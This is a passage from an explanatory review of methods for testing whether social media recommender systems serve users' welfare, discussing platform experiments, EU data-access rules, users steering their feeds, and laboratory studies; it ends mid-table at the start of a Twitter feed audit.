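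If a company changes one of the two feeds halfway through an experiment, researchers will struggle to tell which objective produced the difference between them, or whether the result applies to the feed people have now. The experiment still measures a real difference if its groups run at the same time, but to connect that difference to an objective, researchers need a dated record of the ranking rules for the whole study.

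Published code can also make a new kind of study possible. Moehring found in Reddit's code repository that the ranking formula contained a discontinuity, a point where a tiny difference between posts causes a jump in their ranking. Posts just either side of it are nearly alike apart from their position, so comparing them shows how position affects engagement. Moehring used this in Reddit's politics community to study whether maximising engagement promotes low-quality content. The approach works best for hand-written formulas, because when a trained model makes most of the predictions, the code does not show what the model has learned about users.

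### Private tests and the right to data

Platforms already run experiments that solve the selection problem. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that companies routinely test recommenders on randomly chosen users to maximise engagement, and that outside researchers have little access to the results. Companies occasionally measure welfare too. Meta did so in an internal study of people who stopped using Facebook, and the study became public through a lawsuit. When a company decides which results to release, the public record can be misleading even if every published study is sound. If companies publicly registered their tests before seeing the results, outsiders could at least tell how many results were missing.

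The European Union has given researchers a legal route to some of this information. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to share data, and van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*, distinguishes three kinds of access:

- Authorities can request data under Article 40(1).
- Researchers whom a regulator has approved, or "vetted", can request non-public data under Article 40(4).
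- Researchers can get data that is already public, in real time where possible, under Article 40(12).

Vetted access is the newest of these. Its detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and cover data on how recommendation systems operate (Agence Europe, *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025). Applicants must belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge, and study either "systemic risks" or the measures platforms take against them (European Commission, 2025). They must also consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, assess the applications. Researchers outside the EU can apply, but their research must fit the Digital Services Act's geographical limits (*Data Access for Researchers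 under the Digital Services Act*).

Use of the new route has been modest. The European Commission (2026) counted 49 applications, most of them for social media data, by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the rules took effect. The number of researchers who had obtained data by then may be much lower. The older route to public data worked poorly in its first year. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes inconsistent application forms, platforms that stalled requests, and low-quality data.

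The Act's list of systemic risks includes serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so some studies of user welfare should qualify. A study of people who get less from a feed than they could, like the niche fans in Besbes and colleagues' model, less clearly qualifies. Article 40 also gives researchers data rather than control over feeds, so to assign feeds at random they still need a company's help or a way to change what users see without it.

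### A reminder to sleep

Even a company that controls the feed and assigns users at random can get a result that is hard to interpret. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform worked with 28 celebrities to make short videos in which they gently told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It then randomly chose 10% of its users to receive a boost for these videos. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software ranked each reminder by:

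score = usual score + a fixed bonus

Each user's bonus ended once a reminder appeared in their feed, so nobody received more than one boosted reminder. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, and Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls.

During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group (about 0.06 standard deviations), and total use was 2.18% higher (about 0.02 standard deviations). These are averages over everyone in the treatment group, but only 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93%, a surprisingly large increase for one clip of under thirty seconds.

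The difference outlasted the campaign. The figures below come from weekly records, which give a slightly smaller effect for the campaign itself.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting increase to the recommender. On their account, it had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it showed them few and collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign made it show these users one, and when they responded, it adjusted their feeds to match. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

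Their model makes the reasoning more precise. Let *θ* be the user's real interest in a type of video, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the software's current estimate. Feedback moves the estimate part of the way towards the truth:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × m + ω × θ

Here *ω* is larger when the feedback is more informative. Changing the feed carries a penalty, so the software does it only when the estimate moves by more than a threshold. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, *m* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. With ordinary feedback and an *ω* of 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.26 and the feed doesn't change. If the campaign raises *ω* to 0.6, the estimate rises to 0.38 and the feed changes. The new feed stays in place after the campaign because it depends on what the software learned and no longer on the bonus.

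### Did the algorithm learn it?

Some of the data fit this explanation well. The effect of a charming video should fade within days, but late-night use was still higher two months later. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed did not control, did not change, so the increase probably wasn't simply due to people liking the app more.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the celebrities had in effect advertised celebrity content. They scored each of 38 categories by how often it had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in fans' feeds before the campaign. Categories with higher scores gained a larger share of recommendations. People also became more likely to play recommended videos, but this increase had no clear relation to the score. Advertising should have increased people's interest in celebrity-like videos in particular, so the researchers conclude that the software had changed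 its choices and become better at picking videos within each category.

Other results fit less well with the idea that the software mainly detected an interest in celebrities. The share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9% of its previous level during the campaign and stayed there. The share going to celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5%, and by 0.6% over the following eight weeks. If the software had mainly detected an interest in celebrities, we would expect celebrity entertainment to show the larger and more lasting increase.

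The theory also predicts the largest change among people who previously saw a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the software's predictions would have been least certain for them. The estimates follow that pattern, with an increase of 1.7% in the middle fifth of users and almost none in the top fifth, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The 1.7% increase amounts to about three extra celebrity videos in every ten thousand, or roughly one every eight days.

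A simpler explanation for much of the evidence might be that people enjoyed the clip, kept scrolling, and got into the habit of staying up. The platform ranks videos partly by time of day, and people probably watch different things at 2 a.m. than at noon. More late-night viewing would then shift the day's mix of videos, perhaps towards games and anime, even if the software had learned nothing new about anyone's tastes. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape so many categories, but a change in viewing hours could do both. Comparing feeds within the same hour of the night would help settle this.

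A more decisive experiment would add a third group that received the same reminders but whose responses the platform excluded from the algorithm's training. If their late-night use returned to normal after the campaign, the algorithm's learning would be the likely cause of the lasting effect. If it stayed high, the change would be in the users. Without such a group, a trial on a live platform measures the user's and the algorithm's responses together. A regulator deciding whether to require sleep reminders may want that combined effect, but a researcher studying how a feed affects a person has to separate the two.

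The experiment also did not measure welfare. The extra viewing might mean that people found videos they liked better, and Luo and colleagues describe it as an improvement in matching. It might also mean that people lost sleep, which the platform had given as its reason for running the campaign to reduce late-night use. The reminder may have worked on some people. Late-night use fell slightly among those who had not used the app late at night in the previous week, though the drop could easily be due to chance.

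### Users who steer their feeds

Many users know that recommenders learn from their behavior. A Spotify listener might skip a song he enjoys because he doesn't want a month of similar ones. His skip then reflects what he wants the feed to play in the future and is misleading evidence of his taste.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for such behaviour in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random, so a difference in behaviour between groups could not come from an algorithm serving them different music.

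The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest neither.

Participants who were told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. The group given no information fell about halfway between. Participants who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to get through more music and give the algorithm more data.

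Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet participants who read those instructions gave fewer likes than those who got no information. Participants who expected recommendations also paused and moved around within songs more often, though nobody had told them that the player recorded this.

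If people used likes to get better songs, the information about likes should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did, which they call surprising. This weakens the case, because some of the difference between 11.7 and 6.4 may come from compliance or from habits people brought from Spotify. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence of steering, although people may simply try harder when they have something to gain.

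Steering seems to be common outside the laboratory. In Cen and colleagues' survey, nearly half the participants reported doing it on real platforms, for example by browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared to make their feeds fit their identities and to help posts from marginalised groups reach more people. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 said they had engaged with content, or avoided engaging with it, to influence other people's feeds.

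Users' workarounds can make a platform look better aligned than its objective is. Suppose Marta learns to swipe past dashcam clips as soon as they appear, although she would like to watch them, because she knows that watching would bring more of them. Her feed improves, and judging by the logs, engagement-based ranking now appears to suit her. But the ranking rule hasn't changed, and she is correcting for it herself. A user who didn't know to skip the clips would still get them.

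Behaviour under one algorithm is therefore an unreliable guide to behaviour under another. To find out what people like, researchers can collect ratings that participants know will not affect their recommendations. Participants who notice that their feed has changed may start to click differently, so researchers who change a feed can also ask participants how they think it works, or vary what they tell them about it.

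### One history out of many

Popularity is another poor guide to taste, because it depends on early choices. The best demonstration is still MusicLab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download them. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The control group saw no download counts, and its choices provided the measure of each song's appeal.

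All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, yet a song ranked 26th for appeal came first in one world and 40th in another. Outcomes became more unequal and less predictable when the site listed songs in order of downloads, which made the counts more prominent. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

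Someone who had seen only one world would have found its chart believable and could have explained every hit by its catchy chorus. Each real platform has only one history. When a type of video dominates TikTok, it may be what viewers like most, or it may have been lucky in its first weeks and then grown because the feed kept showing it. The record of what became popular can't show which happened, however many views it contains.

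Assigning individual users to different feeds doesn't solve the problem, because both groups live in the same world, with the same famous creators and running jokes. A ranked feed also helps shape the habits and followed accounts of people who have used it for years, and some of its effects can persist after they switch to another feed.

Researchers need several separate populations that start alike, and a measure of appeal that does not depend on popularity, to find out what a ranking rule does to popularity. Such a test requires many participants because each population, even one with thousands of people, provides only one observation of which songs become hits. With eight populations, a comparison of two ranking rules would have four observations of each. A small site can run this test, but the nearest equivalent on a large platform would be to use different rules in separate countries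 or communities, which already differ in many other ways.

### Creators keep writing for everyone else

Experiments on individuals usually rely on the assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on which feed other people get. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that recommenders can break this assumption because treated users' choices also affect the control group. In the sleep-reminder experiment, both groups used the same recommender, so anything it learned from treated users could also have changed the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the measured difference too small, but that the problem was probably minor because only 10% of users were in the treatment group.

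Fedorova and colleagues use a formal model to show how one group's clicks can improve another group's feed. The model's recommender infers each user's unknown preferences from broad patterns across all users. When a minority has unusual tastes, the recommender may miss their pattern and recommend popular items to everyone. If enough mainstream users deliberately engage with a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough to detect, and the recommender shows the item to the people who want it. If the mainstream users engage with it too much, however, the recommender starts to misclassify them as members of the minority.

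The most important spillover may come through the people who make the content. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn which ones will spread. Over time, this changes what anyone can see, including people who never use a ranked feed.

Suppose a creator's angry posts get 12,000 views and calm posts get 10,000. Researchers then give 1% of users a chronological feed, which doesn't favor angry posts. The advantage of angry posts falls from 2,000 views to about 1,980, so the creator keeps writing them. The participants see the same posts as everyone else in a different order. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing one person's feed, but not the effect of changing everyone's.

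Clementson uses this to explain how experiments can find little short-term effect on people's beliefs even when ranking seriously damages the supply of information. The argument is sound, but it shows only that such damage is possible. The results are equally compatible with no damage, and measuring it takes a different kind of study. Small experiments could also be biased in the other direction. If creators would respond to a universal chronological feed by posting ten times a day to stay near the top, a small experiment would make that feed look better than it would turn out to be.

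It is also unclear how much of creators' behaviour is due to ranking. Munger argues from a supply-and-demand model that the influence of audience feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Creators would still see likes and comments with a chronological feed. If this feedback drives what they post, changing the ranking rule might alter their posts less than Clementson expects.

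To separate the two, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole community, leave the like counts visible, and wait long enough for creators to adjust. In an easier experiment, the platform could give randomly chosen creators extra views whenever they post something calm, then check whether they post more calm content than the other creators do. This would measure how strongly creators respond to reach, but not how a whole platform would change if all its creators competed under the new rule.

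## Laboratory experiments in which the objective is known

In a laboratory, researchers can set a recommender's objective themselves and measure what people prefer before the recommender shows them anything. If people then end up with worse items, the researchers know which items were available, how the software ranked them and what each person would have liked better. On a live platform they would have to guess at most of this, and a simulation uses simulated users instead of real people.

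The weakness of these experiments is their limited realism. Participants typically spend less than half an hour on a task that only loosely resembles a feed, and they take part because they are paid.

### Lotteries ranked for the user or for the platform

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, used lotteries in place of posts or products. Each lottery pays $0, $5 or $10, and lotteries differ only in the probabilities of these payoffs. Shoppers make similar choices. Someone choosing between two toasters at the same price often compares how their customer ratings are spread, and a cautious buyer may prefer consistent four-star reviews to a mixture of fives and ones.

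Schleef first measured each subject's attitude to risk. He offered a coin toss for $10 or nothing, and asked for the smallest guaranteed sum the subject would take instead. The computer then drew a sum between $0 and $10. If it exceeded the subject's answer, the subject received that sum. Otherwise, the subject got the coin toss. Under this rule, people do best by answering honestly.

The answer is the subject's certainty equivalent for the coin toss, the sure sum they value as much as the gamble. Someone indifferent to risk would answer $5, the coin toss's average payout. Of the 296 people who completed the experiment, 113 were risk-averse (they answered less than $5), 118 were risk-seeking (they answered more), and 65 answered $5.

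Schleef converted each answer into a number for risk aversion, *ω*, which is zero for someone indifferent to risk, positive for the cautious and negative for risk-seekers. The value of a lottery to that person, on a scale where a certain $10 counts as 1, is then:

scaled utility = sum over the three prizes of (probability × (prize / 10)^(1 − ω))

The expected utility algorithm ranks lotteries by this number and so serves only the subject. The platform algorithm also counts what the prizes cost the platform:

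platform index = scaled utility − average payout / 10

If a subject would swap the coin toss for $2.50, *ω* is 0.5, and the formula divides each prize by $10 and takes the square root.

| Lottery | Average payout | Scaled utility | Certainty equivalent | Platform index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain | $5.00 | 0.71 | $5.00 | **0.21** |
| 80% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $8.00 | 0.80 | $6.40 | 0 |
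| Even chance of $10 or $5 | $7.50 | **0.85** | **$7.29** | 0.10 |
| Even chance of $5 or nothing | $2.50 | 0.35 | $1.25 | 0.10 |

Take the certain $5 and the 80% gamble. The expected utility algorithm ranks the gamble higher, because 0.80 is more than 0.71. The platform algorithm reverses the order. The gamble costs the platform $8 on average, which cancels its whole value to the subject, whereas the certain $5 scores 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21. This subject values the gamble as much as $6.40 in hand, so taking the $5 instead means a loss of $1.40 in certainty equivalent. (The 80% gamble is only an illustration, because Schleef capped the chances of $10 and of nothing at 50%. The other three lotteries respect the cap.)

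The platform's formula scores the last two rows equally, though one is worth nearly six times as much to the subject. A $10 prize adds 1 to the utility and 1 to the cost, so, like a $0 prize, it leaves the index unchanged. Only the chance of winning $5 affects the index. The platform algorithm therefore shows every cautious subject the lotteries with the highest chance of $5 and every risk-seeker those with the lowest, regardless of how much the subject is likely to win.

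### What the subjects lost, and what they would pay

In each round, the algorithm ranked twenty lotteries and the subject chose one from the top ten. Subjects played ten rounds with each algorithm, in random order. The screen identified each algorithm only as "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2", with no hint of its purpose. Schleef pre-registered the hypotheses and analysed data from 284 people, after excluding twelve whose answers about the coin toss implied implausibly extreme attitudes to risk.

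Subjects adapted to the platform algorithm. They picked the lottery at the top of the list 21.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% with the expected utility algorithm, and went about two places further down the list on average. They still did worse with the platform algorithm, which Schleef estimates lowered the average payout of the chosen lottery by $0.70 per round, from about $6, and its certainty equivalent by $0.57.

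Strictly, these estimates are for a subject who is indifferent to risk. By the same regression, the cautious subject in the table would lose about 22 cents of average payout but only about 5 cents of certainty equivalent, because the platform algorithm offered the safe lotteries that cautious people like. The loss from a single ranking rule can therefore range from large to almost nothing, depending on how closely a user's tastes match the platform's interests.

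Schleef then gave each subject $1 and a slider that set the odds of facing each algorithm for ten more rounds. Leaving the slider at 50–50 was free, and each percentage point of movement cost 2 cents. Subjects paid $0.14 on average for a better chance of getting the expected utility algorithm. That buys seven percentage points, which are worth about 5 cents to someone who gains $0.70 a round from that algorithm. Moving the slider would raise earnings only if the algorithm were worth more than $2 extra per round. Its top recommendations were never worth that much more, so every subject would have maximised earnings by leaving the slider at 50–50.

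The amount people paid was almost unrelated to the amount they stood to gain. In the paper's February 2026 version, Schleef reported that each extra $1 of estimated gain went with $0.15 more willingness to pay, and concluded that people underestimate the benefit of a better algorithm. He dropped that result in July, when the corresponding estimate was $0.08 and indistinguishable from zero. The February conclusion was doubtful anyway, because at these prices an extra dollar of gain justifies paying only if it takes the total gain above $2.

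In the February version, 150 of the 298 subjects paid to get the expected utility algorithm, 88 paid to get the platform algorithm, and 60 left the slider alone. So 37% of those who paid chose the algorithm designed partly against them. Some of them had strong attitudes to risk and probably lost little by it, but the figure is still high for a task that showed the odds on the screen.

This matters for proposals to let users choose among recommenders from competing firms. Schleef doubts that choice alone would protect consumers, and the count supports him. But his subjects had only ten rounds with each algorithm and no description of either. People might choose much better if they were told what each algorithm maximises, and Schleef suggests testing this.

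Even here, the subjects' preferences were not fully known. If the coin-toss question had measured them perfectly, the expected utility algorithm would always have ranked the best lottery first, but subjects chose a lower-ranked one more than half the time. They may have misunderstood the question, made mistakes or not read the list from the top, or the formula may not describe how they feel about risk. The $0.70 loss is more reliable than the $0.57 loss because it is a difference in average payouts and does not depend on that formula.

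### Recommending what people would like to want

Schleef's subjects had a conflict with the platform. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested recommenders for users whose conflict is internal, as the two-minds model describes.

The researchers first asked 898 people to rate 52 social media posts of news articles on how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from people's responses to the other 42.

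In the pre-registered main experiment, 6,488 new participants reported how likely they would be to read each of the 42 posts now or save it for later. The software then recommended one of the remaining ten articles. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one.

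Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random article on every outcome, including how much better off people said they felt. This was true even of the recommender that catered to what people actually wanted.

The two models picked the same article for many participants, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they picked different ones. In this group, the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend an article of personal finance tips. The outcomes in the table are averages on a seven-point scale, except for the choice of article and the payment. The differences in SD are approximations calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

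| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% | −12 points |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 SD |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 SD |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 SD |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 SD |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 SD |
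| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 SD |

This is fairly direct evidence of misalignment, because choosing the recommender by clicks or momentary enjoyment leads to a different choice than choosing it by whether people feel better off.

The click figures need careful interpretation, though, because participants had to read something and could choose only between the recommended article and a random one from a set of ten. So 60% of the ideal-preference group chose a random article over the one that was supposed to match their ideals. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, which let the researchers compare whole groups rather than only the people who had chosen it. The advantage in feeling better off did not depend on whether people had chosen the article.

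On a real platform, people can scroll past finance tips, and those who do get no benefit from them. If only willing readers benefit, an ideal-preference article has to do 1.3 times as much good per reader to match the other articles, because it has 40 willing readers for every 52 of theirs. If the lowest answer on the "better off" scale, 1, means no benefit, the benefit per reader is 2.91 for the ideal-preference articles and 2.20 for the others, a ratio of about 1.32. Seven-point scales aren't designed for this arithmetic, but the result suggests that the two recommenders might do about equally well on a feed where people can scroll past articles.

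The experiment may also understate how tempting a recommender can be. Khambatta and colleagues checked their two models on people from the training study for whom the models would have picked different articles. On the 100-point scales, the ideal-preference choices scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference and only 4.4 points lower on actual preference, so people gave up little of what they wanted. A platform with years of someone's viewing history could probably find articles that are much harder to resist. Khambatta and colleagues expect better models to produce larger effects, which seems right, but the losses in clicks and enjoyment could grow along with the benefits.

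"Actual preference" was also self-reported, because the model learned from answers to a survey question rather than from clicks. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of self-report, and people who report some interest in a paternity scandal may be more interested than they admit.

### Answers that sound virtuous

Participants' finances could not have improved in the few minutes it took to read an article and fill in a form, so when they reported that the finance tips had made them better off, they were expressing a belief about what is good for them. They may also have picked the respectable answer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also mentions the risk that participants give the answers they think researchers want.

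Some of the results count against this explanation. People in the ideal-preference group said they enjoyed their article less and were less keen to read it, whereas someone trying to look high-minded would more likely have claimed to enjoy it. Each participant also saw only one recommendation, so nobody could compare the two kinds and favor the worthier one. This is limited evidence, though, because people can tell that finance tips are more respectable than a paternity scandal without knowing how the experiment was designed.

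Paying is harder to fake than approving, but neither this experiment nor Schleef's gives much reason to treat willingness to pay as a measure of how good a recommender is for someone. No money changed hands in this experiment, and nearly half the participants in a pilot study said they would pay nothing. Schleef did charge real money and found that people's payments were unrelated to what they gained.

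Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to look good by asking people about someone else. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant then designed a news feed for a fictional person. Participants found these feeds more satisfying than a reference feed built to maximise engagement, and the feeds contained more reliable sources, according to ratings by NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites.

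Using a fictional character is a good idea, since people have less to gain from flattering one. But people may prescribe worthier reading for others than they would tolerate themselves. The participants were also judging their own work. Because the researchers screened out four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, the study can describe how people think about the gap but not how common it is.

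A tougher test would let people try both of Khambatta and colleagues' recommenders, then choose one to run their news app for the next month. The researchers could count how many people chose the ideal-preference version and how many of those people were still opening it in the fourth week. People who only claim to like finance tips in a survey would find it tedious to keep reading them for a month.

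### Hurried choices as training data

Behaviour can also mislead, partly because people sometimes act in haste. Lerman argued from existing psychology that recommenders mostly learn people's fast reactions. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested part of this argument in *Automating Automaticity* by training the same kind of algorithm on hurried and unhurried choices.

The fast reaction they studied was favouritism towards one's own group. Participants saw film recommendations three at a time, each with a review and the first name of the person recommending it, as in "Amanda A. recommends". They picked four of the 42 films and would get a link to watch one of the four. The reviews were real, but the researchers added fake names that suggested a particular race and gender. They assigned the names at random, so a name revealed nothing about the film.

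The experiment also randomly assigned participants to high or low time pressure. The high-pressure group had five minutes, was told this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds. One participant compared the stress to playing a Zelda game. The low-pressure group had fifteen minutes, was told this was plenty of time, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

Agan and colleagues expected people to be more biased against films recommended by outsiders, meaning people from another group, when they hurry. In their model, the probability of choosing a film rises with its utility, *u*, but if an outsider recommends it, people act as if its utility were *u*(1 − *b*), and *b* is larger when they hurry. Under their formula, a film with a utility of 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen when a member of the viewer's own group recommends it. If *b* is 0.1 for unhurried people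 and 0.4 for hurried ones, the chance when an outsider recommends it falls to 71% and 65%, respectively. The viewer would enjoy the film equally in every case, but an algorithm that learns from the hurried choices will rank the outsider's recommendation well below the group member's.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 981 people roughly representative of the United States by race, and then with 753 white men, for whom it is easier to define who counts as an outsider. Each time, they trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices, then compared how the two ranked films for the same set of people, whose data they had not used for training.

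| Experiment and condition | Extra chance of choosing an own-group recommendation | Extra places in the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First, rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 |
| First, unrushed | 1.4 points | about 1 |
| Second, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 |
| Second, unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 |

The first experiment fits the theory. Rushed people favoured their own group about twice as much as unrushed people did, and the algorithm trained on the rushed people's choices favoured that group even more strongly. But the evidence is only moderate. The unrushed estimate of 1.4 points was on the edge of statistical significance, and with estimates this uncertain, chance could plausibly explain much of the difference between the two conditions.

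The second experiment is harder to interpret. Neither the rushed participants nor the others clearly favoured their own group, and the rushed participants favoured it slightly less. Yet both algorithms ranked own-group recommendations higher, and the one trained on rushed choices did so more. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many people, which removes much of the random variation in individual choices and exposes small biases.

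Ranking also magnifies small differences. If the predicted chances of each of 40 films being chosen were spread evenly between 14% and 18%, an advantage of half a percentage point would lift a film by five places.

The algorithm magnifies noise in the same way. If the men in one condition picked a few more own-group recommendations by chance, the algorithm would learn that pattern and apply it to everybody. Its rankings would then consistently favour the group for new users and look statistically solid, although the algorithm might have learned something else from a fresh sample of participants. The second experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can have a clear bias when the people it learned from do not, but it is weaker evidence that haste caused the bias.

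People also favour whatever is near the top of a list, so a biased ranking adds to their own bias. Agan and colleagues found early signs of this "double penalty" for outsiders.

As in the two-minds model, Agan and colleagues treat the deliberate choice as the person's real preference, though they accept that nobody can know this for certain. The assumption is reasonable here because few people would defend choosing a film by the first name of the person recommending it. It would be more debatable for a comedy clip, where the quick reaction may be most of the value.

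The lesson for designers is to consider how much thought each recorded action takes. Writing a reply takes more thought than lingering on a post for an extra moment, which takes almost none. But giving more weight to actions that take more thought is only a partial remedy, since people can write angry replies deliberately.

### From one sitting to months of use

Schleef argues that his task was easier than real shopping because the odds were visible and nothing else varied. If people can't recognise the better algorithm there, he expects them to do even worse on a real platform. That may be right, but real users have the large advantage of seeing how earlier choices turned out before they make new ones. Schleef's subjects found out what they had won only after the experiment ended. Someone who buys a bad toaster finds out within a week, and after a year of bad purchases may well stop trusting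 the shop's recommendations.

The algorithms in the lottery and article experiments also did not learn from participants during the task, and participants had no reason to try to steer them, whereas many users of real feeds do try. Over several months, a user and a recommender would each adapt to the other, and the initial loss could grow or disappear.

If one article leaves people feeling 0.37 SD better off, a hundred such articles might not do a hundred times as much good, and the hundredth might do none, because people may tire of finance tips. The 0.37 SD is also measured against the spread of opinions about a single article, not the spread of people's well-being. And participants read the article as part of a paid task in which the alternative was another article, whereas Marta, at nine in the evening, could have chosen to be asleep by half past ten.

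Laboratory studies can be longer and more realistic. In *WatchLens*, Kim and Lee (2026) built an open-source video site where researchers set the recommendation rules. In a first test, thirty students used it for at least twenty minutes a day over four days. The list beside each video offered others from the same category for two days and a mixture from five categories for the other two, with half the students starting on each. The home feed stayed the same.

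Recommending similar videos raised the median watch time per session by 54%, from 700 seconds to 1,079. Kim and Lee did not measure whether the students were glad they watched for the extra six minutes. In the two-minds model, the increase could have come from either better videos or more moreish ones. Their software can show surveys between sessions, so another team could ask students about this fairly easily.

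The largest experiment of this kind measured political attitudes rather than user welfare, but it indicates what a single session can detect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, recruited 8,883 people across four experiments on a site resembling YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each next video from four recommendations. A balanced algorithm offered two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the previous video and one that did not.

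The slanted algorithm changed what people watched. Conservatives, for example, chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos. The algorithm also increased viewing time by 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates and reduced it by 4.9 minutes in another, when the average session lasted 23 minutes. It hardly changed opinions. The largest clear effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

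Liu and colleagues had enough participants to detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04, and the opening video did move some moderates' views, so a sizeable immediate effect of the algorithm would probably have shown up. Their sessions were also long for the field. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. They add that their result can't rule out effects that build up over months or years, or that occur in a small, susceptible group.

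A single session also gives only limited evidence about welfare. It can show that a ranking rule changes what people choose and how they feel right afterwards, but effects on sleep, habits and regret take longer to measure. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough suitable people even for 23 minutes of viewing, and thought they might be near the limit of online recruitment. Running a laboratory study of similar size for months would be harder still, so most evidence about longer use comes from the feeds people already have.

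## Audits that compare a feed with what its users say they value

An audit examines the output of a deployed system without changing the system. To look for misalignment, researchers collect the posts that a platform's algorithm selected for a person and a comparison set, such as the person's chronological feed, then ask which posts the person wants to see. Participants judge posts from their own feeds, which an algorithm may have selected using years of their behaviour. Researchers can usually run an audit without the company's help, using only a browser extension and the participants' consent.

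If an algorithmic feed is angrier than a chronological one, researchers still have to ask users what they want to see before they can call the extra anger a sign of misalignment. Suppose a man follows a politician for her furious speeches and has no interest in her notices about roadworks. An algorithm that shows him only the speeches makes his feed angrier, but it also gives him what he would have picked himself.

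### Twitter's algorithm in February 2023

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's feed with what 806 American users said they valued. Over two weeks in February 2023, participants installed an extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and hid those posts from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts each participant followed. They excluded advertisements.

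Participants then answered questions about each post, with the two feeds mixed in random order. They reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. For posts they considered political, they also reported the post's partisanship, whether the author was hostile to political opponents, and whether the post changed how they felt about each side. Everyone rated both feeds, so differences between people could not distort the comparison.

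The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the chronological ones. The researchers pre-registered these comparisons.

| What participants reported | Difference (SD) |
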